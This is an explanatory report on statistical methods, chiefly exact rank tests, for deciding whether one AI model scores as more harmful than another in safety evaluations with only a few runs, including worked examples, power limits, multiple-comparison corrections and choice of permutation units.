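# Rank tests for comparing the safety scores of two AI models from a few runs

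## Comparing two models from a few runs: scores, runs and p-values

A rank test is a statistical test that compares two groups of measurements using only their order from lowest to highest. The best known is the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, also called the Mann–Whitney test. Rank tests work with very small groups and don't require assumptions about the shape of the distribution behind the measurements. This makes them a natural candidate for a common problem in AI safety, where someone runs the same evaluation a few times on each of two models, A and B, sees that A's scores are lower, and has to decide whether to call A the safer model.

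### What a safety evaluation produces

Most safety evaluations use a fixed list of prompts, many of which a well-behaved model should refuse. The model responds to each prompt, and a judge, usually a second AI model, gives each response a harm score. In this report, a higher score always means more harmful behaviour. The evaluators then average the scores, or count the harmful responses, to get a single summary score for the whole list. One complete pass through this process is called a run.

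The simplest harm score has two values, refused or complied. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, gave each model 440 unsafe instructions and had a judge mark every response as a refusal or a fulfilment. Their summary score is the fraction of instructions fulfilled. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, adds a middle label, "partial", for answers that give limited information with caveats.

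Other evaluators ask the judge for a rating, for instance from 1 to 5. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) uses five levels of severity, numbered 0 to 4, and rescales the average to run from 0 to 100. Its scale runs in the opposite direction from the others (0 is the worst failure), so a reader has to reverse it before comparing scores. Fraser and colleagues instead scored the hate-speech answers with Perspective API, a Google moderation tool that gives each text a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that a reader would find it toxic.

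All of these scores have a lowest and a highest possible value, and many can take only a few values in between, so they are not much like measurements of height or weight. The gaps on a rating scale are also vague. A response rated 4 is worse than one rated 2, but not in any useful sense twice as bad. For such reasons, Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, prefers methods that do not assume a normal distribution (the bell curve).

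### Why runs differ, and why there are so few of them

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it normally picks each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The same model can therefore refuse a request in one run and comply with it in the next. Larsen put 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each, using four temperatures and five random seeds. Depending on the model, the judge's label changed at least once for 18–28% of the prompts.

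Many of these flips cancel out in an average over hundreds of prompts, but not all. When Fraser and colleagues evaluated the same model five times, they found enough spread that a researcher's conclusion might depend on whether the model had been "lucky" or "unlucky". Gautam and colleagues ran a shorter test, with eight scenarios, ten times per model. For safety-trained models, a single run typically landed 8.3 points from the ten-run average on the 100-point scale. With nine runs the gap was only 0.9 points, but this understates the error because those nine runs are also part of the ten-run average. Leaving out one run moves the average by a ninth of that run's distance from it, and 8.3 divided by nine is 0.9. By the usual square-root rule, the average of ten fresh runs would miss the model's true average by closer to three points.

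Some evaluations vary less between runs. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), a test of AI agents (models that act through tools), includes three runs of the same 60 cases. The number of successful attacks was identical in all three runs for 16 of the benchmark's 30 risk categories, and the overall rate barely changed.

Runs can differ even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the token it computes as most likely, because the computation itself varies. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces these differences to rounding, which changes with the type and number of graphics processors and with how many prompts the machine processes together. In one demonstration in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a prompt processed alone and the same prompt in a batch of eight gave answers that diverged at the 58th token, while larger batches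 made no difference. Once two answers diverge, they can keep drifting apart. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) made ten identical runs of coding agents over the same 500 tasks and found gaps of 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst runs. Temperature zero did not make the scores steadier. Those tests measured skill rather than safety, but Larsen also saw labels flip at temperature zero for 5–12% of prompts, and some of those flips came from the judge.

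More runs would help, but evaluators don't do them, mainly because of cost. A single task for an AI agent often uses hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens, according to *HiBayES*, a description of statistical software from the British government's AI Security Institute. Fraser and colleagues note that researchers who fine-tune models usually run each experiment once. When people repeat a safety evaluation, they typically run it three, five or ten times.

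### P-values, false positives and power

*Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) measures how often simulated fraudsters get an AI agent to do what they want. In its main evaluation, GPT-5.4 is the most resilient model and GLM-5 is middling. The order was reversed in one condition, which the researchers ran three times per model to check stability. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded at a rate of 33.3% in all three runs. The average for GLM-5 was 11.1%, with a standard deviation of 9.6 points. That standard deviation is too small for any of the three GLM-5 runs to have reached 33.3%, so every GLM-5 run was safer than every GPT-5.4 run. Does GPT-5.4 have a real weakness in this condition, or would another three runs reverse the result?

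A statistical test starts from the null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no real difference to find. Here, it means that the run scores of both models come from the same distribution, so each possible score has the same probability for both models. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a difference at least as extreme as the observed one. With a p-value of 0.03, two models with the same distribution of scores would show a difference at least this extreme in 3% of such comparisons. People often misread this as a 3% chance that the models are equally safe.

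By convention, researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is 0.05 or less. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a false positive, and the size of a test is its true probability of producing one. A researcher who works at a nominal 5% level wants the size to be 5% or lower, but an approximate test can have a size of 12% even though the software prints "p < 0.05". A test can also be too cautious, with a size of 2% or even zero, which is common with small samples.

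A more cautious test has less power, which is the probability that it detects a difference that really exists. With few runs, power is low unless the difference is large. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Bjarnason and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for its coding agents, detecting a gain of two points takes about nine runs and detecting a gain of one point takes about 36, four times as many. If three runs of each model show no significant difference, the models may be equally safe, or the evaluation may have been too small to tell them apart.

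Statisticians call a test distribution-free when its limit on false positives holds whatever the shape of the scores, whether bell-shaped, lopsided, bunched at zero or split into two clumps. Rank tests have this property because they use only the order of the scores, provided that the runs are suitably independent. Their power still depends on the shape of the scores and the kind of difference between the models.

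### Error bars and t-tests on small samples

Only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics, according to a count cited by Arawjo. Papers that do report statistics usually rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), which implies that the average of many independent measurements is approximately normal even if the measurements themselves are not. The standard error of an average is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the n measurements, and a 95% confidence interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For the difference between two separately measured models, the standard error is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), and the difference counts as significant if its confidence interval excludes zero.

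*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard advice on comparing models' scores. Miller treats the prompts as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions and estimates the model's average score over that set. The standard error formula needs a correction when prompts are related, such as several questions about one passage of text. On one reading test, the corrected standard error was three times the uncorrected one. When both models answer the same prompts, Miller recommends analysing the difference in their scores on each prompt. This removes much of the noise, because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. Anthropic's summary of the paper, *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models' question scores. Miller also recommends collecting several answers per prompt, and warns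 against lowering the temperature to make scores steadier, because that changes the behaviour under study.

All this assumes a lot of prompts. In Miller's worked example, which uses plausible values for the spread, an evaluator needs about 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of three percentage points at the 5% significance level.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) accept the CLT for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that its error bars are usually too short for the growing number of small, specialised ones. For example, if a model refuses all of 20 harmful prompts, its observed compliance rate and estimated standard deviation are both zero. The CLT interval then has no width, which wrongly implies certainty that the model never complies. The Wilson interval, an old alternative for yes-or-no data,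 runs from 0% to about 16% in the same case. At rates a little above zero, the CLT interval can also extend below 0%, which is impossible for a compliance rate.

Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true success rates evenly from between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate across the 80,000 datasets. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained it 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and the shortfall grew with fewer questions. The bootstrap, a popular method that resamples the observed data, also fell short. The Wilson interval did well, and so did a simple Bayesian interval that starts by assuming all success rates are equally likely.

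CLT intervals for the difference between two independently tested models also fell far below their stated coverage at small sample sizes. Intervals from Fisher's exact test, a classical method for yes-or-no data, never fall below their stated coverage, but they are wide, and with three questions per model, 43.5% of them were infinitely wide. The Bayesian intervals again performed well, although they became too wide when the true rates clustered in one region instead of spreading evenly, as they might for models that refuse nearly everything. In general, they still contained the true value at least as often as the CLT intervals.

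The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Miller's methods fit an evaluation with a thousand or more prompts, and those of Bowyer and colleagues fit one with tens of yes-or-no prompts. They disagree somewhat about sizes in between, since Miller accepts a CLT standard error for a coding test of 164 questions. The standard error is probably only slightly inaccurate at that size.

In both papers, however, the sample size is the number of questions, and a run score is already an average over questions. Tables that give a mean and standard error over three runs use the CLT formula on run scores, so the sample size is three. Even if run scores were exactly normal with the same spread for both models, a researcher who declared a difference at 1.96 standard errors would get false positives about 12% of the time with three runs per model, and about 9% with five. Three scores give a poor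 estimate of their own spread, and when they happen to fall close together, the error bar is much too short.

The t-test corrects for this by replacing 1.96 with a larger multiplier, which is 2.78 for three runs per model. Its size is exactly 5% when the scores are bell-shaped with equal spread. If each run averages several hundred largely independent prompts, the CLT brings the run scores closer to a bell curve, and a t-test on five such scores is probably fine.

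That argument fails when the list of prompts is short or the model rarely misbehaves. Run scores then take only a few possible values, or are zero in most runs and much higher in a few. GPT-5.4's three identical scores have a standard deviation of zero, and if both models had produced such a set, the t-test would have to divide by zero. Five scores are also too few to show whether the distribution behind them is close enough to normal. When Bowyer and colleagues tried t-intervals on their simulated yes-or-no data, coverage improved, but at small sample sizes the intervals were more than 1 wide, for a difference between two rates that can only lie between -1 and 1. Arawjo's software, which accompanies the paper, reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

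A comparison of three to ten runs per model therefore needs a method that does not depend on the shape of the score distribution. The method should measure how often chance alone would separate the scores of A and B at least as far as observed if both sets came from the same distribution.

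## How an exact rank test works

The Wilcoxon rank-sum test calculates a p-value by counting the ways the models' names could be shuffled among the runs' scores. If both models have the same distribution of scores, every arrangement is equally likely. The p-value is the fraction of arrangements in which B's rank sum makes it look at least as harmful as it did in the real evaluation.

### Ranking eight runs

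Suppose an evaluator runs models A and B four times each. A's harm scores are 12, 15, 17 and 21, and B's are 19, 24, 26 and 30. The evaluator pools the eight scores and ranks them from lowest to highest, so rank 8 goes to the most harmful run.

| Score | 12 | 15 | 17 | 19 | 21 | 24 | 26 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A | A | A | B | A | B | B | B |
| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

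The test statistic, W, is the sum of B's ranks, 4 + 6 + 7 + 8 = 25. The ranks from 1 to 8 always add up to 36, so A's sum must be 11 and adds no information. The lowest possible W is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 and the highest is 5 + 6 + 7 + 8 = 26.

There are 70 ways to assign four of the eight ranks to B. The values of W over all 70 assignments make up its permutation distribution, which is symmetric around 18. Only two assignments give a W of 25 or more: ranks 5, 6, 7, 8 (W = 26) and ranks 4, 6, 7, 8 (W = 25). The one-sided p-value is therefore 2/70, or 0.029. Two more assignments give a W of 24 and three give 23, so the p-value would have been 4/70 (0.057) for a W of 24 and 7/70 (0.10) for a W of 23.

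A two-sided test also counts equally extreme results in the other direction. Those are the two assignments with a W of 11 or less, so the two-sided p-value is 4/70, or 0.057. B's higher scores are therefore significant at the 5% level only if the evaluator decided before seeing the scores to test only whether B is more harmful. Someone who chooses the direction of a one-sided test after seeing the scores will reject the null hypothesis whenever W is at least 25 or at most 11, which happens 5.7% of the time when the null hypothesis is true. Evaluators who compare two models usually have no direction fixed in advance, so the two-sided p-value is normally the one to report.

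The Mann–Whitney version of the test gives the same p-value. It compares every B run with every A run, 16 pairs here, and counts the pairs in which B scores higher. B's runs at 24, 26 and 30 each score higher than all four A runs, and its run at 19 scores higher than three of them, so the count, U, is 15.

To see how U and W are related, take B's runs in order from the lowest. The lowest has rank 1 plus the number of A runs below it, the second lowest has rank 2 plus the number of A runs below it, and so on. Adding these up for n runs of B gives

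W = U + n(n + 1)/2,

which here is 25 = 15 + 10. Since W and U differ only by a constant, they put the 70 assignments in the same order. MathWorld's *Mann-Whitney U-Test* counts pairs in this direction. Mann and Whitney's own formula counts the pairs that go the other way, which would give 1 instead of 15, so it is worth checking which convention a piece of software follows.

Frank Wilcoxon, an industrial chemist, published the rank-sum test in 1945 in a three-page paper, *Individual Comparisons by Ranking Methods*. According to *The Two-sample Rank-sum Test* (Berry, Mielke and Johnston, 2012), he wanted a quick approximate check on experimental results and covered only samples of equal size. Mann and Whitney (1947) extended the test to samples of unequal size in *On a Test of Whether one of Two Random Variables is Stochastically Larger …*, and tabulated the probabilities for up to eight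 observations in each sample. Berry and colleagues count at least six independent inventions of the test between 1945 and 1952.

### Why the p-value is exact

The proof's one necessary assumption is that the run scores are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Under the null hypothesis, all the scores come from a single distribution, so they are exchangeable if the runs are independent. For simplicity, we also assume that no two scores tie.

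Suppose there are N runs, n of them from B. The runs can be ordered from lowest score to highest in N! ways, where N! is N × (N − 1) × … × 1. Under exchangeability, relabelling the runs does not change probabilities. Since relabelling can turn any ordering into any other, every ordering has the same probability, 1/N!. A given set of ranks for B arises from n!(N − n)! orderings, because the B runs can swap places among B's ranks and the A runs among A's. Every set of ranks for B therefore has the same probability, n!(N − n)!/N!, which is 1/70 for four runs of each model.

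When the null hypothesis is true, the test rejects it at most 5% of the time. Let c be the lowest value of W with a p-value of at most 5%, so the test rejects exactly when W is at least c. Under the null hypothesis, the probability of rejection is the fraction of assignments with a rank sum of at least c. This fraction is the p-value of c, which is at most 5% because of how we chose c. In the eight-run example, c is 25 and the probability is 2/70, or about 2.9%.

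The argument does not depend on the shape of the score distribution, or on using the rank sum. *Randomization Inference* (Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh, 2025) presents a more general theorem, due to Wassily Hoeffding in 1952, that covers any test statistic and any group of rearrangements that leaves the distribution of the data unchanged under the null hypothesis. For any dataset, the test rejects the null hypothesis for a fixed share α of the rearrangements. If the null hypothesis is true, the real data are equally likely to be any of these rearrangements, so the test rejects it with probability α.

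Hoeffding's version sometimes has to decide at random whether to reject, so that the probability is exactly 5%. In the eight-run example, 5% of 70 assignments is 3.5. The assignments with W = 26 and W = 25 account for two, so the two with W = 24 have to supply the other 1.5, and the test rejects at W = 24 with probability 3/4. Few people would want a safety finding to depend on a random draw. Without it, the test rejects only when W is 25 or 26, and the size of the one-sided test drops to 2.9%. The size of an "exact" test in this sense never exceeds the nominal level, but it can be well below it.

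Ritzwoller and colleagues begin their history of the subject with an experiment in which the number 70 also appears. In 1935 the statistician Ronald Fisher described a colleague who claimed to be able to taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first. Fisher prepared eight cups, four of each kind, and served them in random order. A person who could not taste the difference would sort them all correctly with probability 1/70.

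Fisher shuffled the cups, so the equal probabilities came from the design of the experiment. A model comparison has no such shuffle, because each run's label is fixed by the model that produced it. The evaluator therefore has to assume that the runs are exchangeable under the null hypothesis. This assumption fails if, for example, the judge changes between A's runs and B's, and the test may then reject a true null hypothesis far too often.

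### Counting the assignments

Listing assignments by hand soon becomes tedious. Berry and colleagues compare the ages of five male and five female students, and the men's ranks add up to 22. They have to list 39 of the 252 possible assignments to find the one-sided p-value, which is 0.155.

Mann and Whitney found a shortcut, which works by removing the highest score. If the highest score belongs to B, it beats all m of A's runs and contributes m to U. If it belongs to A, it contributes nothing. Write N(u; m, n) for the number of assignments that give U = u with m runs of A and n of B. Then

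N(u; m, n) = N(u − m; m, n − 1) + N(u; m − 1, n).

For example, the number of ways to get U = 14 with four runs each is N(10; 4, 3) + N(14; 3, 4). The first term is 2, and the second is zero because three runs against four make only 12 pairs. The total of 2 matches the two assignments with W = 24. Repeating the step reduces the problem to cases small enough to count directly.

Sills (2024), in *On Integer partitions and the Wilcoxon rank-sum statistic*, shows how to do the same counting with algebra. The method expands the product (1 + zq)(1 + zq²)…(1 + zq^N), which has one factor per rank. Choosing the second term in a factor gives that rank to B. The power of z is then the number of ranks B has, and the power of q is their sum, so the coefficient of zⁿq^w is the number of assignments with W = w. Either method takes a computer almost no time for the three to ten runs that evaluators typically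 have. Ten runs of each model allow only 184,756 assignments, which a computer can check one by one.

Some software uses a normal approximation instead. Under the null hypothesis, W has mean n(N + 1)/2 and variance mn(N + 1)/12, as Sills derives. For the eight runs, the mean is 18 and the standard deviation is 3.46. The observed W of 25 is 2.02 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.043. The exact p-value is 0.057, so the result is significant at the 5% level under the approximation but not under the exact test. The usual continuity correction, which starts the tail at 24.5 instead of 25, gives 0.061.

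The approximation can also give a p-value that is too large. Wilcoxon's 1945 paper compared two fly sprays, with eight trials of each. *How Frank Wilcoxon helped statisticians walk the non-parametric path*, in *Significance* magazine, reports that a program that checks every assignment gives a one-sided p-value of 0.0068 for these data, while the approximations in two standard software packages give values from 0.0077 to 0.0089. Such differences don't matter when the p-value is far below 5%, but with a few runs it is often close to 5%.

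The statistical language R normally computes the exact p-value when samples are smaller than 50, according to Breheny's lecture slides, *Rank Tests*. But its standard function switches to the normal approximation if any scores tie, and Sills points out that this happens even with very small samples. Users have to look for the warning R gives when it switches.

### Other ways to score the ranks

The rank sum gives each rank a weight equal to itself, but other weights are possible. A linear rank statistic has the form

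T = sum of a(R) over B's runs,

where R is a run's rank and a(1), a(2), …, a(N) are fixed numbers, which statisticians call scores. (They have nothing to do with harm scores.) The proof of exactness covers every such statistic, since all assignments remain equally likely. As Breheny stresses, a bad choice of scores costs power but does not cause extra false positives.

The three classic choices are:

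| Test | Score a(i) for rank i | Scores for eight runs |
|---|---|---|
| Wilcoxon | i | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| Median | 1 if i is in the upper half, otherwise 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Van der Waerden | Φ⁻¹(i/(N + 1)) | −1.22, −0.76, −0.43, −0.14, 0.14, 0.43, 0.76, 1.22 |

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so 90% of a standard bell curve lies below Φ⁻¹(0.9). Van der Waerden's scores replace the ranks with roughly the values that a sample from a bell curve would have. The gaps between these values grow towards both ends, so the extreme runs count for more than in Wilcoxon's test. The median test uses only which half of the ranking each run falls in.

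In the eight-run example, van der Waerden's scores give the same one-sided p-value as Wilcoxon's, 2/70. The median test gives a much larger p-value, 0.24, because B has three of the four upper ranks and 17 of the 70 assignments give it three or four. With eight runs, the median test's statistic can take only five values, and the test can reject only when the models separate completely.

Each set of rank scores a(i) suits a particular shape of distribution. Suppose B's distribution is A's moved up by a small fixed amount, and let f be its density and f′ the slope of f. The quantity −f′(x)/f(x) measures how much evidence a safety score of x gives for an upward shift. The most powerful rank test for small shifts sets a(i) to the average of this quantity at the ith lowest of N safety scores. For a standard bell curve, the quantity is x, which leads approximately to van der Waerden's scores. For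 the double exponential distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavy tails, it is +1 above the centre and −1 below it, which leads to the median test.

For the logistic distribution, which resembles a bell curve with slightly heavier tails, the quantity is 2F(x) − 1, where F(x) is the fraction of the distribution below x. The average of F at the ith lowest of the N scores is i/(N + 1), so the best scores to assign to the ranks are 2i/(N + 1) − 1. These rise in equal steps, so they give the same test as the plain ranks Wilcoxon used.

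It is also the best choice in a case that does not involve a shift. *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (Magnani, Sesia and Solari, 2026) cites a 1953 result by Erich Lehmann for a mixture in which most observations in one group behave like those in the other, and a small fraction behave like the higher of two independent draws from the other group. In a safety evaluation, this would describe a model B that usually scores like model A but occasionally like the worse of two A runs.

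These results concern very small differences, and the median test is optimal only in large samples. In simulations by Freidlin and Gastwirth, cited in *Smoothed nonparametric two-sample tests* (2017), the median test was less powerful than Wilcoxon's even for double exponential data. There is little reason to use the median test for a handful of runs.

Other rank scores test for other kinds of difference. *Exact and efficient multivariate two-sample tests through adaptive linear multi-rank statistics* (2022) lists several that increase with distance from the middle rank, such as Mood's scores, which are proportional to the square of that distance. These detect a difference in spread, such as when one model's results vary more than the other's but are no more harmful on average. An evaluator can also put most of the weight on the highest ranks to focus on the worst results.

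The evaluator has to choose the scores before seeing the data. Magnani and colleagues warn that trying several procedures and keeping the most appealing result can inflate the false positive rate, even if each procedure is exact on its own. Their software does use the data to choose a test, but it splits the sample to keep that choice from biasing the result, which requires far more data than a few runs provide.

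### Efficiency against the t-test

Ranking the scores discards the distances between them. If B's worst run had scored 90 instead of 30, W would still be 25 and the p-value would be the same. The t-test's two-sided p-value, however, would rise from about 0.03 to 0.21. The worse run would raise B's average a lot but its standard deviation even more, so the evidence against B would appear weaker.

Because a rank test uses only the order of the scores, it gives the same result after any rescaling that preserves the order, such as taking logarithms. This suits judge ratings, since the gaps between them are vague. The drawback is that a catastrophic run counts no more than one that is only slightly worse than the other seven.

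Ignoring the distances between scores wastes less data than statisticians used to assume. Pitman efficiency, the usual measure of this waste, compares how many observations two tests need for the same power against small differences, in the limit as the samples grow. Mood (1954), in *On the Asymptotic Efficiency of Certain Nonparametric Two-Sample Tests*, computed it for normally distributed data, where the t-test is at its best. Relative to the t-test, the rank-sum test has an efficiency of 3/π, or about 95%, so it needs about 100 observations where the t-test needs 95. The median test has an efficiency of only 2/π, or about 64%.

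This figure depends on the shape of the distribution. Hodges and Lehmann (1956), in *The Efficiency of Some Nonparametric Competitors of the t-Test*, proved that the efficiency of Wilcoxon's test relative to the t-test never falls below 86.4% when the two distributions differ by a shift. *On Hodges and Lehmann's "6/π Result"* (Hallin, Swan and Verdebout, 2013) explains that the worst case is a density shaped like an upside-down parabola. The efficiency has no upper limit, so with heavy enough tails, Wilcoxon's test can need a tiny fraction of the observations the t-test needs.

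Van der Waerden's test looks even better by this measure. Herman Chernoff and Richard Savage proved in 1958 that it is at least as efficient as the t-test for practically every distribution, and equally efficient only for the bell curve. Hallin and colleagues report that Wilcoxon's test can be up to 6/π, or about 1.91, times as efficient as van der Waerden's when the distribution's tails are very heavy, but is less efficient when they are light. When the shape of the run scores' distribution is unknown, neither test is clearly better.

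These are all large-sample results, so they are of little use for four runs. If scores are bell-shaped and the models' true averages differ by two standard deviations, a two-sided t-test at the 5% level with four runs per model detects the difference about 66% of the time. Wilcoxon's test detects it about 49% of the time, partly because W can take so few values that the test's size is 2.9% instead of 5%. With three runs per model, Wilcoxon's test cannot detect a difference of any size at this level.

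### The smallest attainable p-value

A rank test gives its smallest possible p-value under complete separation, when every B run scores higher than every A run. Only one assignment produces that ordering, so the one-sided p-value is 1 divided by the number of assignments, and the two-sided p-value is twice that.

| Runs per model | Possible assignments | Smallest one-sided p | Smallest two-sided p | Size of the two-sided test at the 5% level |
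|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 1/20 = 0.050 | 0.100 | 0% |
| 4 | 70 | 1/70 = 0.014 | 0.029 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 252 | 1/252 = 0.0040 | 0.0079 | 3.2% |
| 6 | 924 | 1/924 = 0.0011 | 0.0022 | 4.1% |

With three runs per model, a two-sided p-value cannot go below 0.10. GraphPad, a maker of statistics software, says the test has "zero power" in this case. The limit is the same whether B's scores are slightly higher than A's or fifty times as high, and whether each run covers a hundred prompts or ten thousand. As long as the test permutes whole runs, only more runs can lower the limit.

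In the condition of the social engineering evaluation where the models' order reversed, every GPT-5.4 run scored worse than every GLM-5 run, the clearest result possible with three runs each. Nobody had predicted the reversal, so the test should be two-sided, which gives a p-value of 0.10. Even if the two models had the same distribution of scores in that condition, one such experiment in ten would separate them completely in one direction or the other. The evidence is weaker still because the researchers tested several conditions, and a reversal could have appeared in any of them. With a fourth run of each model, the test could have reached significance.

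With four runs per model, the two-sided test rejects at the 5% level only if every run of one model scores higher than every run of the other. In the worked example, one of the 16 pairs went the other way, which raised the p-value above 5%. With five runs per model, the test can still reject with two contrary pairs out of 25, and with six runs, it can reject with five out of 36. This is a good reason to prefer five or six runs to four, since a single unlucky run is then less likely to prevent rejection.

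The two models do not need the same number of runs, which helps if one is much more expensive to run. Three runs of one model and five of the other allow 56 assignments and a smallest two-sided p-value of 0.036. For a fixed total number of runs, an even split allows the most assignments. *Nonparametric tests* (2014), a column in the journal *Nature Methods*, uses samples of six and four to show how coarse the test is. The 210 possible assignments produce only 25 different values of W, and a test at the 5% level has an actual false positive rate of 3.8%.

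### Correcting for ten harm categories

Many safety evaluations report separate scores for categories of harm, such as fraud, self-harm and weapons. If an evaluator tested ten independent categories using tests with a size of exactly 5%, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. With four runs per model, each test's true size is 2.9%, which lowers the chance to 25%, still five times the intended 5%.

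The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For ten categories and an overall level of 5%, each test uses a level of 0.5%. The chance of at least one false positive is never more than the sum of the chances for each test, so it stays at or below 5% even if the categories are strongly related.

Few evaluations have enough runs to pass a threshold of 0.005. Four runs per model are too few, because the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 0.014. Five runs per model can pass a one-sided test if the two models' scores separate completely, but the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.0079. A two-sided test therefore needs at least six runs per model, and even then a category counts as different only if at most one of the 36 pairs of runs goes the other way. Holm's method relaxes the threshold for later categories once one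 has passed, but it doesn't help here because the smallest p-value must still be 0.005 or less.

With five runs per model, even if B were more harmful than A in every run and every category, two-sided tests with a Bonferroni correction would not find a significant difference in any category. An evaluator who has only four or five runs can avoid this by choosing one main comparison in advance, such as the average over all ten categories, testing only that at the full 5% level, and reporting the separate category scores as description.

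Closed testing lets the evaluator still make claims about individual categories. Magnani and colleagues combine it with rank tests to count outliers in large datasets, but it also applies to other problems. The evaluator declares a difference in fraud, for example, only if a test at the full 5% level rejects the null hypothesis for every group of categories that includes fraud, from fraud alone up to all ten together. A suitable test for a group is the rank-sum test on each run's average score over the group's categories. Its null hypothesis is that the two models have the same joint distribution of scores across those categories.

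Ten categories form 1,023 possible groups, so the evaluator needs a computer to run the tests. If B is worse in every run and every category, the models separate completely in every group. Each test then gives a p-value of 0.029 with four runs per model, and the evaluator can declare a difference in all ten categories. The method does badly when B is worse in only one category, because noise from the other nine may hide the difference in the larger groups. In that case, Bonferroni with six or more runs per model is more likely to find it. The evaluator has to choose a method before the runs, based on whether they expect a broad or narrow difference.

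## Which units may be permuted: runs, prompts and pairs

A permutation test can shuffle whole runs, single responses, or the two models' labels on each prompt, and the choice can greatly change the p-value. A shuffle is valid if it leaves the joint distribution of the scores unchanged when the null hypothesis is true, which depends on how the evaluator produced the scores. *An Empirical Comparison of Parametric and Permutation Tests for Regression Analysis* (2017) explains that the design of a randomised experiment determines the permutation scheme. Without randomisation, the evaluator has to work out which scores can be swapped under the null hypothesis.

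### Counting 1,000 responses as 1,000 scores

Suppose an evaluator gives models A and B the same 200 harmful prompts five times each, and both models answer every prompt the same way each time. A complies with four of the prompts and B complies with eight different ones. Over five runs, A gives 20 harmful responses out of 1,000 and B gives 40. A rank-sum test that shuffles all 2,000 labels gives a two-sided p-value of 0.012. On the first run alone, with four harmful responses against eight, the same test gives 0.38. The other four runs are exact repeats, so they add no information about how the models handle harmful prompts in general.

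*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) describes the extreme case, where every rerun gives the same results and one model is slightly ahead. Adding reruns can then make the p-value arbitrarily small.

Suppose two models each comply with 10% of all harmful prompts, but with unrelated ones, and never change their answers. In a sample of 200 prompts, one of them will usually look worse by chance. The true standard error of the difference between their compliance rates is √(2 × 0.1 × 0.9/200), or 3.0 percentage points. The pooled test uses 1,000 in place of 200 and gets 1.3 points, which is too small by a factor of √5. At a nominal 5% level, it therefore gives a false positive about 38% of the time, or about 54% with ten runs.

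Real models vary their answers, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a guide to psychological research on language models, calls repeated answers to a prompt conditionally independent at best, because although they may be separate draws, they all come from one model and one prompt. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends basing the sample size on independent units, such as distinct prompts or whole runs, instead of the number of responses.

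Pooling can also make the test too cautious. This happens when the evaluator cares only about these 200 prompts and the answers vary independently from run to run. The pooled test then counts differences in difficulty between prompts as noise, even though both models faced the same prompts.

Some methods produce many numbers from few responses. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar test whether a change of model or prompt alters the responses. They score how similar the responses in each pair are. With 20 responses in each group, this gives 190 similarities within the first group and 400 between the groups, but only the 40 responses are independent draws. Their test therefore correctly shuffles the responses and then recomputes the similarities.

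### These prompts or new ones?

If the evaluator in the example shuffles whole runs, the p-value is 2/252, or 0.0079, because all five B runs score higher than all five A runs. This supports the conclusion that B complies more often than A, but only on these 200 prompts.

It is much less clear whether B would also comply more often on 200 new prompts. The models disagreed on 12 prompts, and B was worse on eight of them. If neither model is worse in general, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as eight to four has a probability of 0.39. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test, which Kübler and colleagues recommend for yes-or-no scores. With many prompts, the test can detect small differences. They found that a compressed version of a large model failed 453 questions that the original answered correctly, and correctly answered 395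 that the original failed. The one-sided p-value was 0.025, although accuracy fell by only 0.3 percentage points over 20,282 questions.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed list of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. NIST, the US standards agency that published the paper, says in its summary, *New Report*, that some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Most safety evaluations use their prompts as examples of what users might ask, so they need the equivalent of generalized accuracy. Performance on the fixed list is enough when the prompts themselves matter, for instance if a developer has to show that a new version still refuses a particular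 set of requests.

*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) shows that the choice of unit changes the standard error of the average difference between two models, but not the difference itself. Its data cover 15 models on a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects, 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. With all 570,000 combinations of question and wording as separate units, the models are clearly distinguishable. With the 57 subjects as units, many models overlap, and three of them could each rank fourth. With wordings as units, the models separate clearly again, even if only 57 wordings are used. The choice of subjects therefore adds more uncertainty than the choice of wording. A safety evaluation with a few categories of harm may have the same problem.

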